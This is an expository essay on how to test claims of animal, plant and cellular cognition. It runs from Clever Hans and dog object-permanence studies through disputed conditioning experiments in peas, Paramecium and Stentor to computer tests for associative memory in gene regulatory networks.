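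The commission reported that it had found no tricks and had ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Carl Stumpf, a psychologist who signed the report, later explained that this covered only the signals animal trainers used, which Busch would have recognised. The commission could not rule out a signal that nobody knew to look for, but many people took the report to mean that Hans could think. Stumpf expected any hidden signal to be a faint whisper through the nose, because he could not believe that a horse would see movements that Busch had missed.

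### Questioners who did not know the answer

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive experiments that autumn, mostly in a tent in the courtyard. He stated in advance that von Osten would be proved right if Hans answered correctly when the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst first befriended the horse until it answered him as readily as it answered its owner. He then alternated between questions whose answers the questioner knew and ones whose answers the questioner did not know, so a tired or upset horse would have done badly on both kinds.

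To test whether Hans could read numbers, an experimenter held up a card that only the horse could see. In one series with von Osten as questioner, the cards showed 8, 4, 7 and 10. Hans tapped 14, 8, 9 and 17 when von Osten had not seen the card, and the correct number each time once von Osten knew the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum.

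| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know | Correct when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Von Osten's supporters already explained such failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer and lost respect for him. This explanation also predicts the results in the table, so Pfungst needed a different control condition to test it. He fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square and had a questioner who knew the answers stand at the horse's side. When Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he gave 2 correct answers out of 35. When he could see the questioner, he was right in 89 per cent of 56 tests. In another 11 tests, he strained so hard to see the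 questioner that nobody could be sure what he had seen, and he was right in 18 per cent of them.

Smaller blinders had given a misleading result. Hans scored 24 per cent in the 25 tests in which he could not see the questioner, 82 per cent in the 44 in which he could, and 72 per cent in the 39 in which it was doubtful whether he could. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as ones in which the horse had seen nothing. Hans was then right in about 34 of 64 such tests, or 53 per cent, which would suggest that he did not need to see anyone.

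### The movement that stopped the tapping

Once Pfungst knew that Hans depended on sight, he watched von Osten more closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten raised his head with a tiny jerk, and Hans drew back his foot. Von Osten did not know he was making these movements. Other people who got answers from Hans made them too, and Pfungst found that he had been making them himself.

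The jerk might have been a reaction to the horse's stopping, so two observers with stopwatches timed the questioner's head and the horse's foot separately. The head usually moved first. The timings were less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, and in one early series most of them had the foot moving before the head.

Pfungst got stronger evidence by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until 14, and Hans tapped 14. All 26 tests of this kind gave similar results. Hans also began to tap whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note, although nobody had asked him anything. The idea that Hans lost respect for questioners who didn't know the answer can't explain any of these results.

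Pfungst reports that Hans's signal was a movement of the questioner's head, so a questioner could turn his back on the horse and still get correct answers. Raised eyebrows and flared nostrils also seemed to work, but Pfungst could not tell whether the head had moved along with them. Some accounts, including *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, instead credit Hans with reading facial expressions.

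The mistakes with the coloured cloths fit the same explanation. When Hans fetched the wrong cloth for von Osten, it had been lying next to the right one in 73 per cent of 63 cases. A horse that confused colours would have made most of its mistakes between particular colours, wherever they lay. Hans was walking in the direction his owner's head and body pointed, and often missed by one place.

These controls refuted the claim that Hans answered by reading, counting or calculating. They also showed that, without anyone meaning to teach him, he had learned to respond to movements so small that practised observers missed them. He could do this from three and a half metres away.

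Stumpf also argued that the case supported the old view that animals lack conceptual thought, at least up to and including hoofed mammals, because four years of patient teaching had produced no trace of it in Hans. This goes well beyond the evidence, since Hans got his carrot for stopping when the questioner's head jerked, and even a horse that could count to four would have had no reason to do so. The experiments established how Hans performed after this training, but not what a horse might learn from a teacher it could not see.

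### Where dogs look for a hidden treat

Object permanence is the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied it in children by hiding things from them. In a visible displacement, the experimenter hides a toy in one of several containers while the child watches, and children can find it by about 12 months. They solve invisible displacements by about the age of two. The version for dogs goes like this:

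1. The experimenter puts a treat into a small container while the dog watches.
2. She moves the container behind one of several screens.
3. She leaves the treat there, where the dog cannot see it.
4. She brings the container out and shows the dog that it is empty.
5. She releases the dog and records where it searches.

The dog never sees the treat leave the container, so to find it by reasoning, the dog has to infer that the treat was left where the container had stopped.

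Early experimenters thought that dogs could find an object after it was moved out of sight inside a container, although they made more mistakes than when the move was visible. Later experimenters tested whether the dogs were simply searching next to wherever the container ended up. When the container finished away from the correct hiding place, or when the experimenter removed it altogether, the dogs' success fell to chance. This suggested that the dogs, like Hans, had been using a simpler cue, in their case the container's final position. *Object permanence in domestic dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) and gray wolves* found that adult dogs and wolves both passed visible displacement tests and failed invisible ones.

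But dogs also do worse when the container is used in visible displacements, as Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014) found in *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*. Those tests involve no unseen movement, so an inability to infer one cannot explain the drop. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), who want AI researchers to learn from such cases, explain in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that the container distracts dogs and that they track it instead of the reward. A dog might therefore fail the invisible displacement test even if it could infer where the reward went.

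That finding weakens the evidence against dogs, but it does not show that they have the ability. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Zentall and Pattison (2016) argue that dogs can understand an invisible displacement and remember for some time where the object went. They also found signs of object permanence with a violation-of-expectancy test, in which researchers show an outcome that would surprise anyone who expected the hidden object to still be there, and see whether the animal looks longer. The dog does not have to choose where to search, so following the wrong thing cannot distort its score in the same way.

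Other experimenters hid a treat in a container and then rotated the apparatus. A dog could pass the test by watching the right container, so the experimenters put up a barrier or turned off the lights before letting it search. Some dogs then did much worse, while others did as well as before. *People permanence* replaced the treat with a person. The 75 pet dogs in the study watched someone hide behind one of two screens, and before they could search, that screen moved next to an empty one. The study concludes that dogs mentally represent their owners when the owners disappear.

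The history of these tests includes both over-attribution and under-attribution, though Voudouris and colleagues present the dogs as a case of under-attribution. Dogs could use the container as a cue in the early tests and were distracted by it in the later ones, so both the early successes and the later failures were weak evidence. There is now fairly good evidence that dogs expect a hidden object to go on existing. The evidence is weaker that they can work out from an empty container where its contents went, which is a separate ability and needs its own test specification.

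### Morgan's Canon and the choice of a default

When the evidence is incomplete, researchers often use a default such as Morgan's Canon. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote in 1894 that we may never attribute an action to a "higher psychical faculty" if we can attribute it to one that "stands lower in the psychological scale". He later added that the rule allows the higher interpretation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty.

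Hans is a good argument for the Canon. Zoologists and explorers said they were convinced after watching him, and his admirers could explain any mistake as stubbornness or a joke at the questioner's expense. People who follow a rule to look for explanations in terms of lower faculties are more likely to use the controls that Pfungst used. But people also had an ordinary reason to suspect signals, since trainers had long used them with horses and nobody had shown that any other horse could add fractions. This evidence about horses would count even without a general rule in favour of lower faculties.

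People often defend the Canon as a principle of parsimony, but there are several ways to measure parsimony. One is to count assumptions. Pfungst's explanation needs separate responses to a stoop, a jerk of the head, a turn to the side and the direction of the body, whereas the single assumption that Hans understood German and arithmetic would cover most of his feats. The philosopher Elliott Sober counts evolutionary changes instead. If two closely related species behave alike, it may take fewer changes for both to have inherited the same mental process than for each to have evolved its own. Parsimony then favours the higher faculty if one of the species is known to have it. Morgan himself denied that an explanation's simplicity shows it to be true.

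Another defence treats the lower explanation as a null hypothesis, the assumption of no effect that a statistical test starts from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this comparison. In the case of the crows and the cars, the null hypothesis is that any difference in nut-dropping comes from other factors, such as the season or the distance to the nearest nut tree. It is the default because the statistics measure how much variation such factors produce. No such calculation justifies favouring associative learning (learning by forming links between events) over causal reasoning. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss, whom the encyclopedia quotes, therefore think that sceptics have to explain why their preferred explanation is the proper null hypothesis.

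The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick would abandon the Canon. He argues that researchers should accept an explanation only when the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether it appeals to a higher or a lower process, and should otherwise suspend judgement. This seems right as a rule about what to believe. Under it, the failures with the container would have left the question about dogs open, and nobody would have needed to assume, before testing Hans, that he could not add. The rule also fits Julian Reiss's view, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how plausible those alternatives were.

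However, suspending judgement does not settle what to do in the meantime. Levin objects that the Canon permits harmful false negatives. This objection has force when a method is easy to try and missing it would be a serious loss, as might be the case with timed drug doses on cells in a dish. That is a reason to run the trial, but it does not make it more likely that the cells can learn.

How much evidence a person needs depends on the costs involved. Suppose a zookeeper wonders whether her raccoons can learn to open a latch by watching the staff. If they can, they will escape, at a cost of £2,000, unless she buys a better lock for £100. The lock is worth buying if the chance that they can learn this way is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of £2,000 is £100. Now suppose a funder is considering a £90,000 project whose results would be worth £100,000 to him if the raccoons have this ability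 and nothing if they don't. He should wait until the chance is above 90 per cent.

Suppose the keeper and the funder both put the chance that the raccoons have the ability at 10 per cent. The keeper should buy the lock today, and the funder should keep his money. Their decisions differ only because of what a mistake would cost each of them. Assuming by default that the ability is absent would serve the funder well but cost the keeper money, while assuming that it is present would serve the keeper well but cost the funder money.

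Suppose raccoons with the ability pass a test 80 per cent of the time and raccoons without it pass 20 per cent of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that a raccoon has the ability by four. The odds start at 1 to 9, so one pass raises the chance to 31 per cent, two to 64 per cent, three to 88 per cent and four to 97 per cent. The funder should therefore wait for four passes. A failure on the first trial would divide the odds by four, lowering the chance to about 3 per cent, and the keeper could then do without the lock.

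This calculation assumes that the tests do not share a flaw. Hans had answered questions correctly for thousands of spectators, but a horse that could add and a horse that watched the questioner's head would both have done well in front of people who knew the answers. Repeating such performances hardly changed the odds between the two explanations. A horse that could add should have done about equally well whether or not the questioner knew the answer, but Hans got 29 of 31 sums right when the questioner knew it and 3 of 31 when he did not.

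## Conditioning experiments on pea plants and single cells

Researchers have claimed that pea plants and single cells, neither of which has neurons, can be classically conditioned. Conditioning is much simpler than the arithmetic people credited to Hans, but testing for it is difficult in the same way, because an organism may do what the claim predicts for some other reason. A pea can grow towards a fan, and a cell can cling to a wire, without having learned to associate either with anything else.

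### What a conditioning experiment has to exclude

Suppose a dog hears 20 short sounds and gets 20 small meals over 100 minutes, and every meal comes with a sound. At the end, the dog salivates at the sound alone. Experimenters can add four comparison groups, each of which rules out a different alternative explanation.

| Group | What it receives | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral stimulus alone | 20 sounds, no meals | Hearing the sound often is enough to produce the response |
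| Sensitization test | 20 meals, no sound until the final test | Repeated meals make the animal respond more to everything |
| Unpaired control | 20 sounds and 20 meals, never close together | Sounds and meals together have an effect without any pairing |
| Random control | 20 sounds and 20 meals at unrelated times | The paired group does better only because the unpaired group has learned that the sound means no food |

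In the unpaired control, food never comes near a sound, so an animal can learn that a sound means no food for a while. It may then respond less to the sound than an untrained animal would, which makes the paired group look better than it should. The random control corrects this by presenting sounds and meals at unrelated times. About four of the 20 meals coincide with a sound by chance, but the probability of food in any minute is one in five with or without a sound.

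The psychologist Robert Rescorla introduced this control. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) discusses his experiments and later ones. They showed that animals don't become conditioned if food is just as common without the signal as with it, even when the number of pairings stays the same. Animals therefore learn that one event predicts another, which takes more than a few coincidences.

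None of these groups can help if the experimenter has misjudged what the organism perceives, or if training changes the organism's surroundings but not the organism. Both problems occur in experiments on peas and single cells.

### Peas, fans and blue light

Most early attempts to condition plants date from the 1960s. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review by Adelman, who found mixed results and no positive result that had been successfully replicated. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) slowed the procedure to suit plants, using stimuli that lasted an hour or more and three days of training.

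The experimenters kept 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each under its own Y-shaped pipe, so each had to grow into one arm or the other. Peas grow towards blue light without training, so the light served as the effective stimulus, as food did for Pavlov's dogs. The neutral stimulus was a breeze from a small fan. In a preliminary test, 30 seedlings with a light on both arms and a fan on one showed no significant preference for either arm.

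The training went as follows:

1. The fan on one arm ran for 90 minutes.
2. The light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour, so the two overlapped for 30 minutes.
3. The seedling had three such sessions a day for three days. The light changed arms between some sessions, so its position was hard to predict without the fan.

For one group, the fan and the light were always on the same arm. For the other, they were always on opposite arms, so a seedling that had learned the relation should grow away from the fan.

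By the fourth day, the seedlings had nearly reached the fork. The experimenters left 19 of them undisturbed in the dark and gave the other 26 the fan without the light. They placed the fan so that, if the pairing from training still held, light would come from the arm opposite the last light. All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew into the arm where the light had last shone. Among those given the fan, 8 of 13 in the same-arm group and 9 of 13 in the opposite-arm group grew into the other arm. A second experiment varied the time of day. Among seedlings trained and tested in the daytime phase of their own daily rhythm, 11 of the 18 given the fan grew towards it, while all ten undisturbed ones again followed the last light. In the two groups trained and tested partly or wholly in the night phase, only 6 of 13 and 7 of 10 undisturbed seedlings followed the last light, and the seedlings given the fan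 showed no sign of learning.

Training half the seedlings with the fan and light on opposite arms was a good control. If peas simply tended to grow towards moving air, those seedlings would have grown towards the fan, but most grew away from it. Sensitization doesn't easily explain the result either, since a seedling that responded more strongly to everything would still be no more likely to grow into one arm than the other.

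The undisturbed seedlings had no fan on the last day. The fan might have disrupted the other seedlings' growth towards the last light, so that they grew into either arm at random. About half would then have grown into the arm that the fan predicted, and 17 of 26 did. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 17 per cent of the time. Adding the 11 of 18 from the daytime group of the second experiment makes 28 of 44, for which the corresponding probability is about 10 per cent. Gagliano and colleagues report much smaller probabilities, 0.0027 and 0.0017, because they compared the seedlings that had a fan with the undisturbed ones. That comparison shows that the fan affected growth, but the effect need not have been learning.

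One result from the second experiment counts against this explanation. Among the seedlings trained and tested entirely at night, only 3 of 15 grew towards the fan. The other 12 grew towards where the light had last been, so the fan had not made their growth random. Peas may respond differently to a breeze at night, though, and this experiment did not include untrained seedlings exposed to a fan for the first time on the last day.

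### A replication with more plants

Kasey Markel, a plant biologist, repeated the experiment with that comparison included and several changes to the design, described in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020). The four main groups had 203 scored seedlings, compared with 73 in the corresponding groups of 2016. An outside observer, who didn't know which treatment each seedling had received, scored them all in random order and counted a seedling only if it had grown more than 5 millimetres into one arm and not at all into the other. In the original work, one experimenter scored the seedlings while the person who had set up the test recorded the results.

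To test whether a fan alone could upset growth, Markel also replaced the preliminary tests with three new groups of seedlings, which were trained with the moving light but no fan. On the last day, one group had no fan, one had a fan on the arm where the light had last shone, and one had a fan on the other arm.

The trained seedlings showed no sign of having learned. Those with a fan on the last day did not differ significantly from undisturbed ones, whether they had trained with the fan and light on the same arm (p = 0.335) or on opposite arms (p = 0.387). But the undisturbed seedlings showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, whereas all those in the corresponding groups of 2016 had done so. Among the 27 scored seedlings never exposed to a fan, the split was close enough to even that chance could explain it.

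Markel wanted to know whether a fan could stop seedlings from following the last light, but these seedlings hardly followed it in the first place. The experiment therefore also left open whether the fan could have produced the 2016 result by disrupting growth.

Markel also had to discard about 40 per cent of the seedlings, mostly because they reached the fork too early or too late. The 2016 paper reports no such losses. Losses could distort the results if the rates differed between groups, but in Markel's four main groups the rates were similar, at 35 to 38 per cent.

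### Stray light and other differences

The original team, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020), disputed the null result in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*. They argue that an effective stimulus must always evoke its response, as food did in Pavlov's dogs. Light did not always do so in Markel's experiment, so they would not expect a fan paired with light to have any effect. They suspect that stray light interfered. They had kept their mazes about 20 centimetres apart in a dark room of 5.3 square metres, whereas Markel had packed the mazes into a cabinet of 1.5 square metres, where light could leak between mazes or reflect off the walls.

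Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, concedes that the seedlings stood closer together and under brighter background light than in the 2016 experiment, and that their inconsistent growth made learning harder to detect. But the 2016 paper did not state the spacing, and in its video the mazes look less than 20 centimetres apart. Markel also adjusted images from the two experiments to a common brightness scale and found that much of the apparent difference in background light came from the cameras.

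Markel finds the original result the more surprising one. Other researchers who study growth towards light usually shine it from one side for 3 to 24 hours. Seedlings of thale cress, a common laboratory plant, have barely begun to bend after one hour. The peas had only one hour of light at a time, mostly from above, and in earlier sessions the light had come from the other arm. Yet in 2016 every undisturbed seedling trained during its own daytime grew towards the last light many hours later.

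The comparison with Pavlov's dogs is weaker than it looks, because the dogs only had to salivate when food arrived, not the next day. Markel's peas may have bent towards the light while it was on and lost that direction later, which would mean the light was an effective stimulus during training. Neither team measured how fast the seedlings bent. If the light was effective, the replication was a fairly good test, because a learned response to the fan had a weaker opposing tendency to overcome than in 2016. If stray light reached the seedlings from all sides, the fan predicted very little and the replication was a poor test.

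Several other differences remain. Markel used the variety Green Arrow because Massey Gem was unavailable, and thinks it unlikely that one variety could learn and a close relative could not. That is reasonable about learning, but Markel accepts that the varieties might differ in how strongly they follow light. Markel asked for the part numbers of the original lights and got no reply. Markel also describes the fan intensity as identical, but the papers give fan speeds of 5,000 revolutions per minute in 2016 and 10,000 in the replication. Neither side mentioned this in the exchange.

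*Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2024 review, still presents the original finding as something that Gagliano and colleagues demonstrated. Another review, *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, suggests that disputes about plant intelligence concern the interpretation of the evidence more than the evidence itself. That may be true of electrical signals in leaves, which everyone agrees exist, but the pea evidence itself is in doubt because one laboratory reported the effect and the other did not find it.

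### *Paramecium* and the baited wire

*Paramecium* is a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria. The psychologist Beatrice Gelber began training it while a doctoral student at Indiana University, and published her first results in 1952. She repeatedly dipped a platinum wire into a small pool of liquid containing the cells, first coating the wire with bacteria on every third trial. When she later put in a clean wire, more cells clung to it than before training.

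Gelber had two comparison groups, one with no training and one with the same number of trials with a clean wire. Neither showed the change, so repeated contact with the wire was not enough to cause it. In later experiments, the cells did not approach the wire in the dark. The effect lasted at least three hours when she spaced out the training trials, but not when she ran them close together. Gershman and colleagues point out that bees and people also remember better after spaced training.

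But neither of Gelber's comparison groups had received any bacteria. Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with *Paramecium*, thought the bacteria explained all of her results. He suggested that their waste products, such as carbon dioxide, made the cells more likely to stick to surfaces. He also thought some bacteria stayed in the liquid where the wire had been, so the cells that gathered round the clean wire were simply feeding. He showed that adding bacteria made more cells attach to the bottom of the slide, and that after training, liquid from near the wire was full of bacteria, unlike liquid from further away.

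Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the liquid between trials. She reported that after training, a baited wire attracted more cells than the same food without a wire. She complained that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she had and put them into distilled water instead of the usual culture fluid. She wrote that the amount of steak in a dish depends on whether there is a hungry dog in the room. Jensen answered that her stirring was too weak to spread the bacteria, and that she overestimated what a cell can sense and do by comparing *Paramecium* to a dog.

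Katz and Deterline then tested Jensen's explanation. They reproduced Gelber's main result, stirred the liquid vigorously after the last training trial, and tested the cells again. The effect disappeared, which is consistent with Jensen's explanation because stirring would spread out the leftover bacteria. But vigorous stirring may also disturb the cells. The psychologist James McConnell remarked that a well-trained rat might refuse to run a maze if it had just been shaken hard.

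Gershman and colleagues offer a third interpretation. Once the stirring had spread bacteria everywhere, food was as common away from the wire as near it, and Rescorla's animals also stopped responding to a signal under those conditions. This is possible, but the cells would have had to learn very quickly, from one bout of stirring, that the wire no longer predicted food.

They conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning" and that her critics won for poor reasons. They have a good case on the second point. The Scientist's *Can Single Cells Learn* reports that many researchers rejected her findings because they thought it implausible that so simple an organism could learn. Jensen's experiments also differed too much from hers to show what happened in her slides. But his failure to prove that leftover bacteria caused the effect doesn't mean that Gelber ruled them out.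 An unpaired control, with the wire and the bacteria given at separate times, would have done much more to rule them out, because the liquid would have received just as much food.

*Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium*, another 2021 review, is more cautious. It describes many studies of learning in *Paramecium* as hard to interpret because they lack suitable controls, and treats leftover bacteria as a serious alternative explanation for Gelber's results.

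Experiments on escape from narrow tubes show how a good control can settle such a case. In 1940 French reported that *Paramecium* cells got faster at leaving a tube by swimming downwards, and some researchers thought the cells had learned that swimming down brought relief from the walls. Hinkle and Wood later tested *Stentor*, another single-celled pond organism, in a tube with its exit at the top. The cells still swam downwards more and more often, so escaping by swimming down could not explain the change.

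The strongest older evidence for conditioning in *Paramecium* may be a 1979 experiment by Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid. They trained cells to avoid a vibration, and the learning disappeared in a random control where the vibration did not predict the unpleasant stimulus. Because the control cells also received both stimuli, the experiment answers the kind of objection Jensen raised against Gelber better than her own comparison groups did. But Gershman and colleagues describe results with shock and heat as inconsistent, and they mention changes in the liquid's chemistry among other possible explanations. Conditioning in *Paramecium* is therefore plausible but not established.

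### Habituation in *Stentor* and *Physarum*

The evidence that single cells habituate is much better. *Stentor coeruleus*, a trumpet-shaped cell visible to the naked eye, contracts into a ball when jolted and cannot feed until it stretches out again. It therefore benefits from ignoring harmless bumps, such as those from drifting algae. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers jolted dishes of these cells once a minute, and the cells gradually stopped contracting.

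Habituation needs only one kind of stimulus, so there are fewer rival explanations. The main one is that the cells are tired or injured. Experimenters test this by tapping harder, and a habituated *Stentor* still contracts at full speed. They can also let the cells rest and then repeat the series. The cells respond as strongly as they did at first, but they stop responding sooner. *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* examines this faster relearning, which animals also show. Tiredness alone would not explain it, because the cells have recovered before the second series starts.

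The method is also easy for others to repeat. *Studying Habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Chudinov and Marshall, 2023) provides a protocol for it. The published account of the pea experiment lacked such details, and even the spacing of the mazes was disputed.

Repeatable behaviour does not show how the cells store the change. *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) reports that drugs that block protein production speed up habituation in *Stentor*, contrary to their effect in animals. Habituation also survives cell division. UCSF, whose researchers did the work, says that *Stentor* uses molecular machinery like that of human neurons. This can be true despite the drug result, since *Stentor* and neurons may share some parts and use them differently. But the drug result supports Figdor's caution about assuming that two organisms have the same ability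 because they pass the same test.

The species tested can matter as much as the method. Around 1900 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings found that *Stentor roeseli* tries a sequence of responses to repeated irritation, such as bending away, reversing the beat of its hairs, contracting, and finally letting go and swimming off. Later researchers, who used a different species of *Stentor*, reported that they could not reproduce this, and experts largely dismissed his work. An experiment published in 2019 used *S. roeseli* and found the sequence again, so the failed replication had led experts to credit the organism with too little.

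According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, the single-celled slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can learn to ignore chemicals that it would normally avoid, and can pass this change on to another cell by fusing with it. The change is probably a lasting one inside the cell, since an effect that existed only in the surroundings could not spread through fusion. The transfer does not show what the change consists of. For example, a cell that had absorbed some of the chemical might pass that on too.

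### A weak tap before a strong one

In 2026 a Harvard group led by Sam Gershman, the lead writer of the 2021 reassessment, reported what may be classical conditioning in *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the experimenters gave a weak tap, which makes relatively few cells contract, and followed it one second later with a strong tap, which makes most contract. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds, roughly the time a cell needs to stretch out again.

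If the cells had learned that a weak tap comes before a strong one, more of them should contract at the weak tap. According to Rambler's *Одноклеточный организм без мозга оказался способен к условным рефлексам*, a Russian news report on the preprint, the share of cells that contracted at the weak tap first rose and then fell. Cells that received only weak taps showed no such rise. Gershman's group concludes that *Stentor* had associated the two taps, which would make it the first single-celled organism known to learn by association. That claim of priority seems to conflict with the group's earlier defence of Gelber.

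The design has some advantages over the earlier ones. A tap leaves no food in the water, so Jensen's objection does not apply. A cell responds within moments, whereas a pea plant takes a day, and a single dish holds dozens of cells. The experimenters also know that the cells can detect both stimuli, because some cells contract in response to each.

But a comparison with weak taps alone does not exclude sensitization. A series of strong taps might make the cells more responsive to any tap, including a weak one. Habituation would then reduce the response as the series continued, producing the same rise and fall as conditioning followed by habituation. A control group that received strong taps at times unrelated to the weak ones would distinguish the two explanations, but the press accounts mention no such group.

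In such a group, the weak taps could come every 45 seconds as before, and the same number of strong taps could come at random moments in between. If the rise depends on pairing, it should be absent or much smaller in this group. If it appears there at full size, strong taps alone are enough to cause it, and the claim of conditioning fails. The experiment would need no new equipment and would take the same time as the original.

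### How to settle the other disputes

A similarly small change to the pea experiment would separate learning from disturbed growth. Gagliano's team always placed the fan so that a trained seedling should grow away from the last light. They could also have placed it so that a trained seedling should grow towards that light. Learning and the tendency to grow towards the last light would then favour the same arm, so nearly all the seedlings would grow there if they had learned what the fan means, but only about half would if the fan just disturbs their growth. Even ten seedlings would be informative, because all ten would grow into that arm by chance only about once in a thousand attempts.

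This test requires undisturbed seedlings to grow reliably towards the last light, and Markel's did not. The two sides had never agreed how reliably seedlings had to do this before a replication could count. They could have required, for example, that 90 per cent of undisturbed seedlings grow towards the last light before anyone starts training with fans. Markel's set-up would then have failed this check, and the two sides would have argued about spacing and reflections before the main experiment instead of after it. Gagliano's team would also have had to say in advance which lights, fans and distances the effect depends on.

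For *Paramecium*, an experimenter could move trained cells into fresh liquid without bacteria and put untrained cells into the liquid in which the others had trained. The trained cells should still cling to a clean wire if Gelber was right, and the untrained cells should cling to it instead if Jensen was right. To address McConnell's worry about shaking, the experimenter could move both groups with equal care and let them rest for an hour before the test, since Gelber had reported that the effect lasted longer than that. Jensen and Gelber disagreed about how much stirring was enough, but exchanging the liquids would make stirring unnecessary.

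Failures to condition an organism need their own control. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports attempts to condition flatworms, which have brains and which McConnell had reported conditioning decades earlier. In one test with 18 worms, the experimenters paired weak ultraviolet light with shocks over five blocks of training. Responses to the light did not increase; they changed by an average of −0.07 per block, well within the range of chance. The older reports may have been wrong, or the newer protocol may not have suited the worms.

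A null result like this is more informative if the same equipment and scoring can detect conditioning in an organism that everyone agrees can learn. But the organism being tested may still need a different kind of stimulus or a different timescale, as the peas needed hours where Pavlov's dogs needed seconds. The organisers of a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh on learning in single cells, announced in McGivernLab's *Events*, regard it as unresolved whether methods developed for animals can be used unchanged on microorganisms. If they can't, a failure with those methods is weak evidence that a cell cannot learn, but anyone who claims that it can must still find a method that works and show that the pairing of stimuli causes the response.

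## Gene regulatory networks tested for conditioning

A gene regulatory network is a set of genes that raise or lower one another's activity. A gene is active when the cell uses it to make a product, usually a protein, and some of these proteins attach to DNA and change the activity of other genes. Levin and his colleagues have investigated whether such a network can learn as Pavlov's dogs did, without any change to the connections between its genes. Most of this work uses computer models, so leftover bacteria and stray light cannot affect the results. An experimenter can also save a model's state, run the treatment, then return to the saved state and run the control. The same individual can therefore serve in both groups from the same starting state, which is impossible with a dog.

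### Two ways to model a network

The simplest models, called Boolean models, treat each gene as either on or off. Every gene has a rule, such as "C turns on if A is on and B is off", and the computer applies the rules repeatedly until the network settles into one state or a repeating cycle. Because these models have no levels between on and off, they cannot represent a response that weakens a little each time.

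Other models use differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. Suppose a cell makes 10 units of a protein an hour and breaks down a tenth of its stock every hour. The stock settles at 100 units, because at that level the cell breaks down as much as it makes. If another gene halves production, the stock settles at 50.

A network needs a loop to keep a record of the past. *Complexity reduction by symmetry* explains that if signals only travel forward, the output may lag behind the input or blur it, but cannot preserve an earlier state. Two genes that repress each other form a loop. Whichever is on keeps the other off, so a brief signal can flip the pair, and it stays flipped. *Improvement of the memory function of a mutual repression network* describes cellular memory as a switch to a second steady state that outlasts the signal. The ordinary thermostat has no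 such mechanism, and it was unchanged after fifty draughts.

### Choosing three nodes and pairing two of them

Biswas, Manicka and colleagues (2021), in *Gene regulatory networks exhibit several kinds of memory*, predicted several types of memory in networks from a wide range of organisms. Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022), in *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, extended the work from Boolean models to differential equations, and from genes to proteins and other molecules. Each gene or molecule is a "node" of the network. The test for conditioning goes roughly as follows:

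1. Choose one node as the effective stimulus, one as the neutral stimulus and one as the response.
2. Let the network run undisturbed until it settles.
3. Stimulate each of the two stimulus nodes alone. Continue only if the effective one changes the response and the neutral one does not.
4. Stimulate both together.
5. Release both and let the network settle again.
6. Stimulate the neutral node alone and see whether the response now changes.

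In the models with differential equations, stimulating a node means holding it at 100 times its highest normal level or at one hundredth of its lowest. The response counts as changed if its average at least doubles or falls by at least half. The computer tries every ordered choice of three nodes, which gives six combinations in a network of three nodes and 720 in a network of ten.

Biswas and colleagues distinguish five kinds of memory, and only one of them corresponds closely to Pavlov's experiment.

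| Kind of memory | Training | Result that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Effective-stimulus memory | Effective stimulus alone | The response stays changed after the stimulus ends |
| Pairing memory | Both together | The response stays changed after both end |
| Transfer memory | Effective stimulus alone | The neutral stimulus now changes the response |
| Associative memory | Both together | The neutral stimulus now changes the response |
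| Consolidation memory | Both together | The neutral stimulus changes the response, but only after a delay |

The transfer test can also serve as a control for sensitization. If the neutral stimulus triggers the response after the effective stimulus has been applied alone, the network did not need pairing. However, the 2022 definition of associative memory does not require a network to fail the transfer test, and the methods do not describe a full unpaired control, in which both stimuli occur but never together. Simulating this control would take only one more run for each combination.

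### How many networks passed

Few of the Boolean models showed conditioning. In a patent application, *Methods For Modulating The Function Of Biological Regulatory Networks*, Levin and Biswas (2022) report associative memory in two of 35 published models. One describes part of the machinery of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and the other describes the development of a type of immune cell. In the cancer model, the gene WEE1 could activate PP2A from the start, but TPX2 could do so only after it had been active together with WEE1. The application also describes a successful test in a model of the mammalian cell cycle, which is hard to reconcile with a count of two unless that model was outside the 35.

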